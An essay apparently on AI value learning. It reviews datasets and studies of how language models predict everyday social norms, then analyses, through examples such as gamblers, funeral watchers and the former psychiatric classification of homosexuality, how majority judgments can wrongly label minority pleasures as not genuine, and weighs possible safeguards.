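Researchers later merged Social Chemistry with several similar collections into the Commonsense Norm Bank. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) describes it as about 1.7 million judgments in a common question-and-answer format. Its creators released it as a description of what participants thought, not a standard of right and wrong. They used it to train Delphi, a system that takes a short description of an act and returns a moral verdict.

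Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, report that Delphi handled unfamiliar situations better than off-the-shelf language models, but that it had little awareness of other cultures and reproduced common social biases. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that they too focus mainly on whether models match human judgments of carefully chosen scenarios. A system could get a perfect score on such a test by predicting which acts people condemn, without being able to tell which acts people enjoy.

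NormBank, which Caleb Ziems and colleagues published in 2023, includes more detail about circumstances, such as the setting (a restaurant, for example) and people's roles (waiter or customer). Workers judged whether a behavior would be expected, okay or unexpected in each situation. These judgments would help a robot waiter, but they don't show whether a behavior reflects a person's values, since playing a slot machine is normal for a casino customer whether they love it or dread it.

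### Datasets that record who answered

Giving each act a single label hides disagreement and forces designers to choose a reference group before they collect any data. If a dataset keeps each person's answer along with their age, country and religion, someone can later work out what Italians, or people over 60, thought. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) lists many datasets that do this. One dataset of moral sentiments records each annotator's income, religion, sexual orientation, politics and answers to a questionnaire about moral values.

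Several of the newest datasets record details about their raters, but the questions are familiar. For *MM-SCALE* (2026), people in the United States and Britain rated how morally acceptable various actions would be in a pictured setting, and could choose to give demographic information. For *PluriHarms* (2026), participants rated how harmful various requests to an AI system were, and answered demographic and psychological surveys. The study found systematic disagreement about harm, which a dataset of majority verdicts would have hidden.

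*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) describes a simpler task, in which ten people read each scenario and chose the preferable of two actions or called it a draw. About 7 percent of the roughly 23,000 answers were draws, and the researchers counted each as half a vote for each action. Raters favored actions that showed a particular trait at similar rates across all the demographic groups the researchers recorded. So the choice of raters doesn't always matter much, at least when the question is what somebody should do in an ordinary situation.

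Other datasets record people's own preferences. PRISM, from 2024, contains 27,172 comparisons in which 1,500 people said which of several chatbot replies they liked best. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces its largest successor, Community Alignment, which has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The median participant made 67 comparisons, up from 19 in PRISM, so researchers can learn much more about each person. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, and participants explained their choice in 44 percent of the comparisons.

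These answers are closer to what a value learner needs, because participants speak for themselves. But choosing a reply is also behavior, and it can have more than one explanation. Someone who always picks the most flattering reply may value flattery, or may be swayed by it and wish they weren't. Community Alignment records the choice and sometimes a reason, but not whether participants were glad to have that preference.

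Zhang and colleagues also found that any survey about values can miss preferences that none of its answer choices reflect. They asked 15,000 people in the same five countries to choose among replies that reflected different values, such as religious tradition or personal independence. Preferences varied widely within every country. But when the researchers put the same questions to 21 language models in English, nearly all the replies favored secular values and self-expression, and they matched only 41 percent of people's preferences. In most sets of four replies from one model, none favored tradition, so a dataset built by asking people to choose among such replies would not show that some of them wanted a traditional one.

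To fix this, they asked a model for four replies at once that represent diverse values, which raised the share of sets with a traditional reply from 15 to 60 percent. A survey about the slot-machine player would need similarly varied answer options. If observers can choose only between "enjoys gambling" and "can't stop," nobody can report that the player goes to the casino because it is warm and the staff know their name.

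### Predicting the average American

Designers might not need these datasets if language models can predict what people would say. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 555 scenarios, such as singing in an elevator or crying on a bus, which combine 37 behaviors with 15 situations. Each of 555 Americans had rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers then asked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, to estimate the average rating for each scenario.

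GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89 percent of the variation in the averages (an R² of 0.89). They were off by 0.68 points on average, and every one of the 555 people was further from the group's averages than that. Three models that came out later in 2025 also did well:

| Model | R² | Average error (points) | Share of people it beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 99.1% |
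| Gemini 2.5 Pro | between 0.82 and 0.91 | 0.76 | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 98.0% |

The comparison with people is a little unfair, because the models estimated an average while the people gave their own ratings. Strimling and colleagues reply that someone rating an act's appropriateness is already reporting what they take to be a shared standard. *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* describes a fairer comparison on the same scenarios, in which 320 people also had to estimate the average. Six language models still clearly outperformed the average person. People often gave extreme answers, as if an act were simply right or wrong, even though they were asked to predict what a whole population would say.

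Some of the models' mistakes were odd. GPT-4.5 estimated that Americans would rate waving to a friend in one's own room 3.02, but they rated it 7.72. Most of the models rated reading in church as fairly inappropriate, perhaps because they treated it as reading a novel during the sermon, while people may have thought of hymns and scripture. The models also tended to err in the same direction, with correlations between their errors of 0.29 to 0.60.

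These shared errors matter if a designer wants to use several models as a panel of observers. In the study with 320 people, averaging several models' estimates barely improved them, while averaging people's estimates improved them greatly because people make different mistakes. Combining people's and models' estimates gave the best results. Agreement among five models about the slot-machine player should therefore be treated as much weaker evidence than agreement among five independent observers.

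### Why an accurate average says little about one person

An R² of 0.89 means that GPT-4.5 could predict which scenarios Americans approve of. Much of the variation in approval is between acts as different as fighting in church and drinking water in a park. The R² does not show that the model could predict what any particular American thinks.

We can estimate the difference from the figures that Strimling and colleagues report. About 40 people rated each scenario, and the median standard error of the averages was 0.32 points. A standard error is the spread of individual ratings divided by the square root of the number of raters, so for a typical scenario

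spread of individual ratings ≈ 0.32 × √40 ≈ 2.0 points

If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a typical person's rating is about 1.6 points from the average, on a scale whose ends are only nine points apart. A model that predicted every average perfectly would still miss individual people's ratings by about that much.

A bigger problem for a value learner is that even if a model could predict each person's ratings perfectly, it would predict what they think of an act, not whether the person doing it enjoys it. Suppose two people play the same slot machine for the same three hours every evening, one happily and one in misery. "Playing a slot machine in a casino" describes both, so the model must give both the same rating. In the odds calculation we used for an observer's verdict, that rating has a likelihood ratio of 1.

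A model could instead estimate what share of nightly players enjoy playing. If the correct estimate were 70 percent, it would be a sensible starting point for judging a player we know nothing else about. But the estimate would be the same for every player, and a system that treated them all as enjoying the game would still be wrong about three in ten.

### How models do outside the United States

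Averages can also hide differences between countries. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with the survey of 90 societies in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*. The researchers asked the models to estimate each society's average rating for each of the 150 scenarios.

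All four models underestimated the differences between the societies, on average by more than half. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given act. The average correlation between their estimates and the survey results ranged from 0.23 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about 11 percent of the variation between societies, compared with 89 percent for the variation between scenarios in the United States.

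Asking in the local language improved the models' answers modestly. Asking GPT-5 about university students, who made up most of the survey's participants, hardly helped. None of the models could reproduce the differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, in either English or Arabic. The survey's samples are unrepresentative, but participants' values matched those in representative surveys fairly well. Stronger models released since then may do better.

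The models did best on kissing, flirting and other acts that people object to as vulgar, perhaps because people write more often about cultural differences in these acts than about differences in how they read newspapers. This is encouraging, because disagreement about vulgar but harmless acts matters most for the tie-breaker. But we can't tell whether a particular person enjoys flirting from whether their society disapproves of it.

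When the researchers didn't name a society, the models' answers were closest to the models' own estimates for the United States in three of four cases. In the fourth, the US estimates were second closest. The answers were not especially close to what Americans had actually said. A designer who asks a model what "people" think may therefore get a rough picture of what Americans think without having chosen them as the reference group.

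Liu, Samir and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?*, found something similar by a different method. They took the plots of 80 films from China, India, Iran and the United States, and had GPT-4 and people from each country write rules of thumb about them. Other people from the same countries then rated the rules. GPT-4's rules were about as accurate as the human ones, except for a small gap in China, but more generic. GPT-4 may be accurate partly because it sticks to rules that nearly everybody accepts.

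The researchers also asked GPT-4 to rate some rules as a person from each country would. Its ordinary ratings were closest to those it gave as an American and furthest from those it gave as a Chinese person. This compares GPT-4 with its own imitations of people from each country, so it doesn't show how close its ordinary ratings were to real people's.

The rule "It is bad to work all of the time" is especially relevant to value learning. Chinese raters agreed with it moderately, but GPT-4, answering as a Chinese person, most often disagreed. A system that relied on GPT-4's stereotype could watch an exhausted programmer in Shenzhen work until nine every night and conclude that they liked it. The raters had limitations too, since many lived in English-speaking countries, and the researchers first showed them pictures of cultural icons to bring their home culture to mind.

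### Which Americans the models resemble

Within the United States, models may match some groups better than others. Galarnyk and colleagues gave 11 models the 400 rules that had each been rated by 50 people, and asked what portion of people would probably agree with each rule. They counted how many steps each model's answer was from a group's most common answer. For example, if women most often chose "75–90%" and a model chose "50%," the distance was 1.

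Nine of the 11 models were closest to people under 30, and the other two to people in their thirties. Eight were closest to people who earned between $75,000 and $100,000 a year, and three to people who earned less than $30,000. Six were closer to women and five to men. Galarnyk and colleagues conclude that models tend to match younger and wealthier adults, and worry that other groups' views will be lost.

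The evidence about age is more convincing than the evidence about income. Only 15 of the 100 participants earned between $75,000 and $100,000, and each rule went to half of the participants, so that group's most common answer usually came from seven or eight people. No model was closest to the richest participants, who earned more than $100,000. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. But the study raises a fair concern that a designer who uses a language model in place of a survey adopts a reference group without knowing who is in it.

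### The question about pickles

None of these datasets records judgments about whether a behavior reflects what a person really values. People have rated whether acts are rude, harmful, legal, appropriate or preferable, and which replies they themselves like. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier research focused on what is socially acceptable, but the question it adds is who will punish a person for breaking a norm, and how. Hardly anyone seems to have collected people's opinions about what somebody else really values, except in psychology experiments like those on the true self, which used a small number of invented characters.

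One of the confessions in Social Chemistry shows why acceptability ratings are no substitute. Its author likes pickles but always pretends to hate them, so that their partner, who loves them, can have them all. Compare this person with someone who really does hate pickles and also gives them to a partner who loves them. Here is how a worker might label "giving your partner your pickles" in each case:

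| Question | Likes pickles | Hates pickles |
|---|---|---|
| How good or bad is it? | Good | Good |
| How many people would agree? | 75–90% | 75–90% |
| How much cultural pressure is there? | None either way | None either way |
| Is it legal? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the person control it? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the person like pickles? | Yes | No |

Only the last question distinguishes the two people, and it is not in the dataset. A system that orders groceries for either of them when their partner is away needs the answer. Watching them eat won't help, since neither ever eats a pickle at home. More ratings of how kind it is to give away pickles wouldn't help either.

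Social Chemistry comes closest to asking about compulsion in its question about control, where workers said whether an action is something you do or control, or something you experience. But they answered about the action in general, and their instructions gave washing the dishes and being stuck in an earthquake as examples. Playing a slot machine would count as something you do, even for a player who feels unable to stop.

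The rules about smoking have the same gap. Forbes and colleagues print nine of them, drawn at random from 451. According to these rules, it is bad to smoke, you shouldn't smoke indoors, and it is okay to ask someone not to smoke in your car. None of the nine covers whether smokers enjoy smoking or wish they could quit, though a friend would often want to know that first.

### An item that asks about genuineness

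To collect genuineness judgments, researchers would need to ask observers about a particular person and compare their answers with that person's own. *Beyond Consensus* lists a partial precedent, a dataset called crowd-enVENT, in which people described events from their own lives and rated the emotions involved, and readers then rated the same descriptions. The same method could work for habits.

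A volunteer would first describe something they do regularly. For example: "I play slot machines at the same casino most evenings, from seven until about ten. I put the rent aside first. Last Tuesday I stayed an hour longer than I had planned, and I ate dinner in the car." Volunteers would leave out how they feel, because otherwise observers could simply repeat it. Some observers could see a longer version with the feelings included, to show how much difference they make. The volunteer and the observers would then answer matching questions:

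| The person who does it | Observers who read the description |
|---|---|
| How do you feel while you are playing, and an hour later? | How does this person feel while playing, and an hour later? |
| If you could lose the wish to play, at no cost and without anyone knowing, would you? | Would this person choose to lose the wish to play? |
| What is your main reason? | What would this person's main reason be? |
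| Does playing reflect what you really value? | Does playing reflect what this person really values? |
| | On a separate page: how acceptable is it to play most evenings? |
| | Have you ever done this regularly yourself? |

The second question is the most useful because researchers can check observers' predictions against what the person says, whereas nobody can check directly whether gambling reflects someone's real values. The question includes "without anyone knowing" so that people don't say yes only to please their families. Every question would allow "not sure" and an answer in the person's own words, so that someone could mention the warm room and the friendly staff.

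The question about reasons is meant for cases like the person who dances in the kitchen, is ashamed of it, and might well choose to lose the wish to dance. If they say this is because of what their parents taught them, researchers can treat the case differently from that of a gambler who says gambling makes them miserable. People don't always know their own reasons, but even an imperfect answer would add information that the existing datasets lack.

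Observers should not see one another's answers. According to *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), people's moral judgments respond to information about what a community has already decided. If later observers could see that the first few had called every gambler an addict, their own answers would add little.

Researchers would keep every answer separate and then look at cases that acceptability ratings cannot distinguish. Suppose 200 people who play slot machines most evenings take part, and 80 would give up the wish to play while 120 would keep it. The observers all consider nightly gambling equally unacceptable, so their acceptability ratings can't separate the two groups. Their predictions would help only if the observers said "would give it up" about a larger share of the 80 than of the 120. If most observers said it about nearly every player,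 asking the players themselves would be better, and a designer would know that before building a system that relied on the observers.

Such a dataset need not be very expensive. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* collected about 23,000 answers, ten per scenario. The same number of responses from observers could cover the habits of 2,300 people, at ten per person, though each response would take longer.

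People's own answers would not settle what they value. A player may say they would keep the wish to play because they can't bear to admit they have a problem, and people who volunteer to describe their habits to researchers may be less ashamed of those habits than most people are. So when observers disagree with the person, the dataset should record the disagreement rather than automatically count it as the observers' mistake. Offering free help to stop, as in the proposed test with gamblers and runners, could show who was right in some of these cases.

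Researchers could also give the same descriptions to language models and score each prediction against the person it concerns rather than an average. GPT-4.5 beat every human participant at predicting what Americans find appropriate, but we can't tell from that result whether it could identify the 80 players who want to stop.

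## How majority judgments treat minority ways of living

Observers who can recognize most unhappy gamblers may still misjudge people whose habits they find strange. Suppose 1,000 people spend most evenings watching livestreams of strangers' funerals, a habit nearly everyone else finds morbid. Of these viewers, 700 enjoy the habit and value it. They like the music and the stories, and watching makes them calmer about dying. The other 300 watch compulsively, go to bed upset and would love to stop.

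### The thousand funeral watchers

Suppose that disapproving observers say "not genuine" about 90 percent of the compulsive watchers and 80 percent of the contented ones. If one observer judges each person, the verdicts look like this:

| Observer's verdict | Contented watchers | Compulsive watchers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not genuine" | 560 | 270 | 830 |
| "Genuine" | 140 | 30 | 170 |

Two thirds of the "not genuine" verdicts are wrong. Asking more observers and following the majority produces even more errors. If about 80 in every 100 observers say "not genuine" even about a contented watcher, the majority verdict will be "not genuine" for all 1,000 people. A system that accepts that verdict is right about the 300 compulsive watchers and wrong about the other 700. Assuming that everyone enjoys the funerals, without asking any observers, would have produced only 300 errors.

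The system does much better if it weighs a verdict by its reliability. A single "not genuine" multiplies the odds of compulsion by 0.90 / 0.80, or 1.125:

odds of compulsion = (300 / 700) × 1.125 ≈ 0.48

That leaves about a 67 percent chance that the pleasure is genuine, barely below the system's initial 70 percent. A verdict of "genuine" changes the estimate more, raising it to 82 percent, because observers give that verdict to 20 percent of contented watchers and only 10 percent of compulsive ones.

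The system's next step should depend on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If it steps in after every "not genuine" verdict, it disturbs about two contented watchers for each compulsive one it reaches. Blocking the livestreams would make sense only if leaving a compulsive watcher alone were more than twice as bad as interfering with a contented one. Mentioning once that help is available does so little harm that it is probably justified.

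This reasoning requires knowing that 70 percent of watchers are contented, and for a rare habit, nobody may have measured that share. A system that started from even odds would put the chance of compulsion at 53 percent after a "not genuine" verdict. If it acted on the more probable explanation, it would treat 560 contented people as compulsive, even though it had weighed the evidence correctly.

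A large panel can still help if the system uses the size of the majority. With 100 observers who make their mistakes independently, a compulsive watcher gets about 90 votes of "not genuine" and a contented one about 80. A system that required at least 86 votes for a verdict of "not genuine" would misclassify only about 80 of the 1,000 people. But setting that threshold requires knowing how much disapproval is normal for this habit, and observers who all find funerals morbid for the same reason don't make independent mistakes.

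### How psychiatrists classified homosexuality

American psychiatrists officially classified homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973. *The removal of pluto from the class of planets and homosexuality* points out that religious and legal prohibitions came before modern psychiatry. Drescher (2015), in *Out of DSM*, traces how medical theories then took over from them. The German psychiatrist Richard von Krafft-Ebing called homosexuality a degenerative disease in 1886. Sigmund Freud disagreed and considered it arrested development, not an illness.

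After Freud's death in 1939, most psychoanalysts followed Sandor Rado, who held that heterosexuality was the only biological norm and that homosexuality was a phobic avoidance of the other sex, caused by inadequate parenting. In value learning terms, Rado assigned gay men the same reward function as everyone else and attributed their behavior to faulty planning. On this reading, a gay man really wanted women but avoided them out of fear. The American Psychiatric Association listed homosexuality as a "sociopathic personality disturbance" in the first edition of its diagnostic manual, the DSM, in 1952, and as a "sexual deviation" in the second, in 1968.

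These psychiatrists had met many gay men, but mostly as patients or prisoners. To see how much this can distort an expert's view, suppose that 30 percent of the compulsive funeral watchers seek help, compared with 2 percent of the contented ones. A therapist who treated everyone who sought help would see 90 compulsive watchers and 14 contented ones, and could truthfully report that 87 percent of the funeral watchers they had met were compulsive.

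Hooker (1957), in *The Adjustment of the Male Overt Homosexual*, looked for gay men whom clinicians did not normally meet. The Mattachine Society, an early gay organization, helped her recruit 30 who were not in therapy, and she matched each with a heterosexual man of similar age, education and IQ. Two experts in the Rorschach inkblot test then rated every man's psychological adjustment from his test record, without knowing which men were gay. One expert rated 22 of the gay men and 23 of the heterosexual men as average or better. The other put 22 of the gay men and 19 of the heterosexual men in that range.

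Hooker also gave each expert the records in their matched pairs and asked which man was gay, a task similar to the proposed side-by-side test for gamblers. Guessing would get about 15 of the 30 pairs right. One expert got 17 and the other 18, and both picked the wrong man in seven pairs. The result reflects poorly on specialists who used the same inkblots to diagnose homosexuality. However, 30 pairs are too few to rule out a slight ability, since someone who is right 60 percent of the time would average 18.

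A third expert worked from stories the men told about pictures. One man, a 37-year-old ceramics worker, mentioned homosexuality in one set of stories but not in another, and the expert judged the two sets separately. From the set that mentioned it, he described someone withdrawn, perturbed and "a little guilty," and rated him average. From the other, not knowing the man was homosexual, he described a very healthy man and "a good father and husband," and rated him above average. The man had lived in what Hooker calls a "homosexual marriage" for about six years. The two sets of stories also differed in other ways, so this is only an anecdote.

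Hooker was careful about her results. Her sample was not random, and she had excluded five visibly disturbed men from each group. The inkblot test might miss a disorder, or a disorder might affect only a man's sex life. Her two Rorschach experts gave the same rating to only 19 of the 60 men, so the ratings were imprecise. The Association for Psychological Science adds that she found a few statistically significant differences when she scored the records herself, but not enough to tell the groups apart reliably. Still, psychiatrists had claimed that homosexuality was always a symptom of severe disorder, and one healthy gay man was enough to refute that claim.

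The diagnosis still remained in place for another 16 years. Drescher names gay activism as the most important cause of its removal. Activists disrupted the psychiatrists' annual meetings in 1970 and 1971, and then won places on the program. In 1972 a gay psychiatrist, John Fryer, addressed the meeting in disguise as "Dr. H Anonymous," because his colleagues might have ended his career if they had recognized him. A system that only collected people's judgments would have had no equivalent of those protests, and in 1970 those judgments were still overwhelmingly against gay people.

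In the American Psychiatric Association's *Homosexuality and Sexual Orientation Disturbance* (1973), the psychiatrist Robert Spitzer gave the rationale for no longer diagnosing homosexuality as a mental disorder. He proposed that a condition is a disorder only if it regularly causes distress or goes with a general impairment in functioning. Many gay people were satisfied with their orientation and functioned well. Spitzer argued that if falling short of what society considers optimal were enough for a diagnosis, psychiatrists would also have to diagnose celibacy, religious fanaticism and vegetarianism. He added that removing the diagnosis did not mean calling homosexuality normal or as valuable as heterosexuality.

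The association's trustees accepted the proposal in December 1973. Psychoanalysts who objected forced a referendum, in which 58 percent of about 10,000 voters upheld the decision. But many psychiatrists had not changed their minds about gay people. Time's *Sexes* reports a survey from four years after the vote, in which 69 percent of the first 2,500 replies to 10,000 questionnaires said that homosexuality was usually a "pathological adaptation," and 18 percent disagreed. Respondents may not have been typical, but the two results are compatible, because psychiatrists could accept Spitzer's rule about what counts as a disorder without thinking any better of gay men's lives.

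The trustees also replaced the old diagnosis with a new one, "sexual orientation disturbance," for gay people who were distressed by their orientation or wished to change it. In 1980 the third edition of the DSM renamed it "ego-dystonic homosexuality," where ego-dystonic means at odds with how a person wants to be. The category let therapists go on trying to make gay people heterosexual, even though it appeared to respect the person's own judgment. Critics asked whether short people who were unhappy about their height were mentally ill too. The association dropped the category in 1987, but *Proposed declassification of disease categories related to sexual orientation* recounts that the World Health Organization adopted a similar one three years later. Like the person who loves dancing but has learned to be ashamed of it, many of these patients had learned to see themselves as the majority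 did, and their doctors then treated that view as the patients' own judgment.

### When outsiders see it first

Outsiders are sometimes right about minorities. Some unusual habits are compulsions, and some communities impose a way of life on members who would leave if they could.

Dismissing every outsider's opinion as prejudice would discard strong evidence, and gambling is the obvious example. To diagnose gambling disorder under the current DSM, a clinician must find at least four of nine signs within a year, along with distress or impairment. The signs include lying about gambling, relying on other people for money and endangering a relationship or job by gambling. A partner who keeps lending money to a slot-machine player may notice several of these long before the player admits to anything. Venue staff may see a customer ask for a loan, which was one of the strongest signs in the survey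 that Thomas and colleagues describe.

The Peoples Temple, a religious group led by Jim Jones, is a far worse case. In the late 1970s about a thousand of its members moved from California to Jonestown, a settlement in Guyana. In April 1978 a group of relatives and former members publicly accused Jones of censoring members' mail and preventing them from leaving, and warned that he was threatening mass suicide. In June a woman who had escaped described rehearsals for it in a sworn statement. When Leo Ryan, a US congressman, visited that November, many residents told his party they were happy, though more than a dozen asked to leave with him. Gunmen from the settlement killed Ryan and four others, and more than 900 people died at Jonestown the same day, about 300 of them children.

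Residents who praised Jonestown to Congressman Leo Ryan's delegation may have been sincere or afraid of what would happen after the visitors left. A system that relied on their statements would have left them there. A poll of the general public might also have missed the danger, because Jim Jones had been a respected figure in San Francisco, where he chaired the housing authority. The people who recognized the danger had received letters from Guyana or had been there themselves.

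In both cases the outsiders could point to evidence besides the practice itself, such as loans, lies or confiscated passports. Rado's followers mostly had no such evidence. They treated a man's attraction to men as the symptom, so they saw no reason to change the diagnosis when a gay man seemed perfectly well.

### Counting the same disapproval twice

The observers' disapproval of how someone lives can affect their verdicts about what that person values. In many proposals for AI systems, this disapproval would count a second time, because the system also tries to satisfy everyone's preferences, including preferences about how other people live.

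The philosopher Ronald Dworkin called these external preferences. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, illustrates the idea with Dworkin's example of a law school that excludes Black applicants. A white applicant may favor the policy because it improves their own chances of admission, which is a personal preference, or because they despise Black people, which is an external one. Dworkin thought that a calculation of everyone's welfare should ignore external preferences. Otherwise, a person's chance of getting what they want depends partly on how much other people like them or approve of how they live, which Dworkin called a form of double counting.

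H. L. A. Hart replied that leaving out external preferences would be undercounting, since the people who hold them are entitled to equal concern too. Chang thinks that "double counting" begs the question, because external preferences look like an extra count only to someone who has already decided that they shouldn't count. Chang still excludes them, because if satisfying a prejudice counts for anything, a large enough majority can justify any treatment of a small enough minority. R. M. Hare had dismissed such cases as unrealistic because no majority hates anyone intensely enough. Chang answers that the hatred doesn't have to be intense if enough people feel it.

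The norm tie-breaker makes double counting easier to pin down. Suppose that an evening of funerals is worth 10 to a contented watcher, and that each of 12 neighbors would pay a price of 0.5 to make it stop. If the system adds up everyone's preferences, including external ones, the total is

10 − (12 × 0.5) = 4

and the watcher may carry on. Now suppose the system also asks the neighbors whether the pleasure is genuine, and their verdicts persuade it that there is only a 50 percent chance. If a compulsive evening is worth nothing to the watcher, the expected total becomes

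(0.5 × 10) − (12 × 0.5) = −1

and the system helps to put a stop to it. The neighbors' disapproval has been at work in both terms, once as a preference and once disguised as evidence. Even someone who agrees with Hart that the neighbors' wishes should count has no reason to accept this, because nobody else's wishes get to shrink the other side of the sum.

Armstrong discusses part of the problem in *Combining individual preference utility functions*, worrying that simply adding up people's preferences may give a majority too much power. One remedy would be to delete all preferences about other people. This would protect the funeral watcher, but it would also delete a relative's wish to free someone from Jonestown and most people's wishes about their society. A milder remedy would delete only preferences for other people to suffer. Armstrong thinks people might agree to this compromise, but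 admits that wanting a higher status is hard to separate from wanting others to have a lower one. The milder remedy also wouldn't do much for the funeral watcher, whose neighbors don't want anyone to suffer and may believe they are helping.

Neither remedy addresses the verdicts. "That isn't a genuine pleasure" is a belief, so a filter that removes only preferences won't remove it. A designer who wants to keep prejudice out of the system also has to deal with prejudice in the verdicts.

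### Asking people who share the practice

The simplest safeguard is to include people who enjoy watching funerals on the panel. Random selection will rarely do this. If one person in 50 shares a pleasure, a random panel of ten will include none of them about 82 percent of the time.

But funeral watchers, like experienced slot-machine players, have reasons to defend what they do. Suppose they say "not genuine" about only 5 percent of the contented watchers and 15 percent of the compulsive ones. A majority vote among them would then judge everyone's watching genuine and miss all 300 people who want to stop, which is the reverse of the outsiders' error. Their rare "not genuine" judgments would still be useful. One such judgment from a fellow watcher triples the odds of compulsion, raising its probability from 30 to 56 percent, while the same judgment from a disapproving outsider raises it only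 to about 33 percent.

Members of a minority don't always defend their own way of living. Drescher notes that some mid-twentieth-century gay organizations accepted the theory that homosexuality was an illness, because that seemed better than being considered immoral, and cooperated with professionals who offered cures. A panel drawn from those organizations might have confirmed the diagnosis. A panel of Jonestown residents would have been useless unless it included former members, who would have been harder to find and might have been afraid to talk.

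Researchers could test a panel of practitioners by asking the panel and a group of outsiders to predict who will accept free help to stop the practice, then checking which group predicted better.

### Letting the person overrule the verdict

Another safeguard would let each person reject the observers' verdict. Suppose that 90 percent of the contented watchers say they value the funerals, and so do 60 percent of the compulsive ones, out of embarrassment or denial. If the system believes everyone's answer, it is wrong about 70 contented watchers and 180 compulsive ones. These 250 mistakes are far fewer than the majority's 700, and slightly fewer than the 300 the system would make by assuming that every watcher is contented.

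The 180 are the safeguard's main drawback. The psychologist O'Donohue similarly complains that for some sexual disorders in the DSM, a simple denial seems to be enough to rule out the diagnosis. He also suspects that psychiatrists have become too afraid of repeating their mistake about homosexuality. The 70 are easier to overlook, because they enjoy the funerals but agree with the neighbors that they shouldn't, and so don't want to overrule anybody. The ego-dystonic diagnosis, counting from its first version in 1973, was in effect a 14-year trial of this safeguard on people in their position, and the safeguard did not protect them.

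A designer could reduce both groups by asking people in private, more than once, and by asking what they would want if nobody else would ever know. A system should also give less weight to the endorsement of someone who can't safely leave. Many people at Jonestown didn't have their passports or a way home, and an outsider who knew that would have had good reason to doubt what they said in front of Jones.

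### Requiring evidence of distress or harm

Psychiatrists have since extended Spitzer's test to other unusual sexual interests. According to *DSM-5 and Paraphilic Disorders*, the fifth edition of the DSM uses "paraphilia" for any intense, persistent and atypical pattern of arousal, and a paraphilia is not in itself a disorder. An expert interviewed by Psychiatric News says it can become one if it causes distress or impairment, or if it inherently involves people who don't consent and the person has acted on it. So a man can enjoy cross-dressing three times a week without having a disorder.

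A system could adopt the same policy and classify a pleasure as "not genuine" only if it had evidence of distress or harm apart from the pleasure itself. It would then have no grounds to classify the contented funeral watchers' pleasure that way. It could still take into account the distress of a slot-machine player who cries on the way home, whether or not the neighbors approve of gambling.

Some evidence suggests that the policy suits the people it was meant to protect. *An Evolutionary Psychological Approach Toward BDSM Interest and Behavior* describes a Dutch comparison of 902 people who practiced sadomasochism with 432 who did not. Those who practiced it had no more psychological problems and reported somewhat better well-being. The answers were self-reported, and contented people may have been more likely to take part, but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the interest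 is itself a disorder. Denmark removed sadomasochism from its national list of diagnoses in 1995, and Sweden, Norway and Finland followed between 2009 and 2011. *Depathologization of Consensual BDSM* (2019) reports that discrimination fell significantly after the DSM proposals became public. This evidence is weaker because it comes from requests for help to an advocacy group, and attitudes may have been changing anyway.

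Disapproval causes distress, which can then be mistaken for evidence of a disorder. A gay man in 1957 could lose his job, family and freedom, and if he was miserable, a doctor could count the misery as a symptom. Krueger, Reed and colleagues (2017), in *Proposals for Paraphilic Disorders in the International Classification of Diseases*, try to prevent this mistake in the World Health Organization's manual. When a practice is solitary or involves only consenting adults, they would require for a diagnosis either a significant risk of injury or death, or marked distress that is not simply a result of rejection, or fear of rejection, by others. According to *A brief unstructured literature review on the history of paraphilias*, the finished manual no longer includes fetishism or sadomasochism as diagnoses.

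This is an improvement, but somebody still has to decide where a person's distress comes from. In the survey that Time reported, 70 percent of the psychiatrists believed that gay people's problems had more to do with their own inner conflicts than with stigma. If those psychiatrists had applied the new rule, they would have concluded that the distress was not due only to rejection, and kept the diagnosis. A designer could rely less on such opinions by comparing people who share a practice, some living among tolerant neighbors and others among intolerant ones. If the distress mostly disappears among tolerant neighbors, the practice is probably not the cause.

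The policy can also miss people who are not distressed. A child who has grown up in a coercive group may be cheerful because they have never heard of another way to live. O'Donohue argues that an adult who feels no distress about being attracted to children may be more worrying than one who does. The DSM addresses that case through harm to others, which is a reason to restrain someone whether or not the desire is genuine. The cheerful child shows neither distress nor obvious harm, so a system may need to check whether the child is free to learn about alternatives.

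### Ignoring norms where judges split

A designer might instead use shared judgments only where agreement is broad. For example, the system could use a verdict to break a tie only if at least 75 percent of observers agree on it. This would have worked reasonably well for divorce in Kenya, where disapproval was below that threshold even before it fell by half.

But this safeguard fails where prejudice is strongest, because observers are less likely to split the smaller and more despised a minority is. Between 80 and 90 percent of observers condemn each funeral watcher's pleasure, so the rule doesn't apply. Among psychiatrists in the survey who had an opinion, 79 percent considered homosexuality pathological, and that much agreement would also have kept the rule from applying. The rule would be more likely to protect a gambler in France than in Indonesia, where far more people disapprove of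 gambling.

The rule also has a drawback when the majority is right. If a coercive group persuades enough journalists and politicians to praise it, opinion will divide and the system will ignore the relatives' warnings. Researchers could test different thresholds on old opinion surveys to see how many norms each would have caught among those that later collapsed. They would also need to include practices that people now rightly condemn, because otherwise a threshold that ignored every norm would score best.

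### Modeling groups of observers separately

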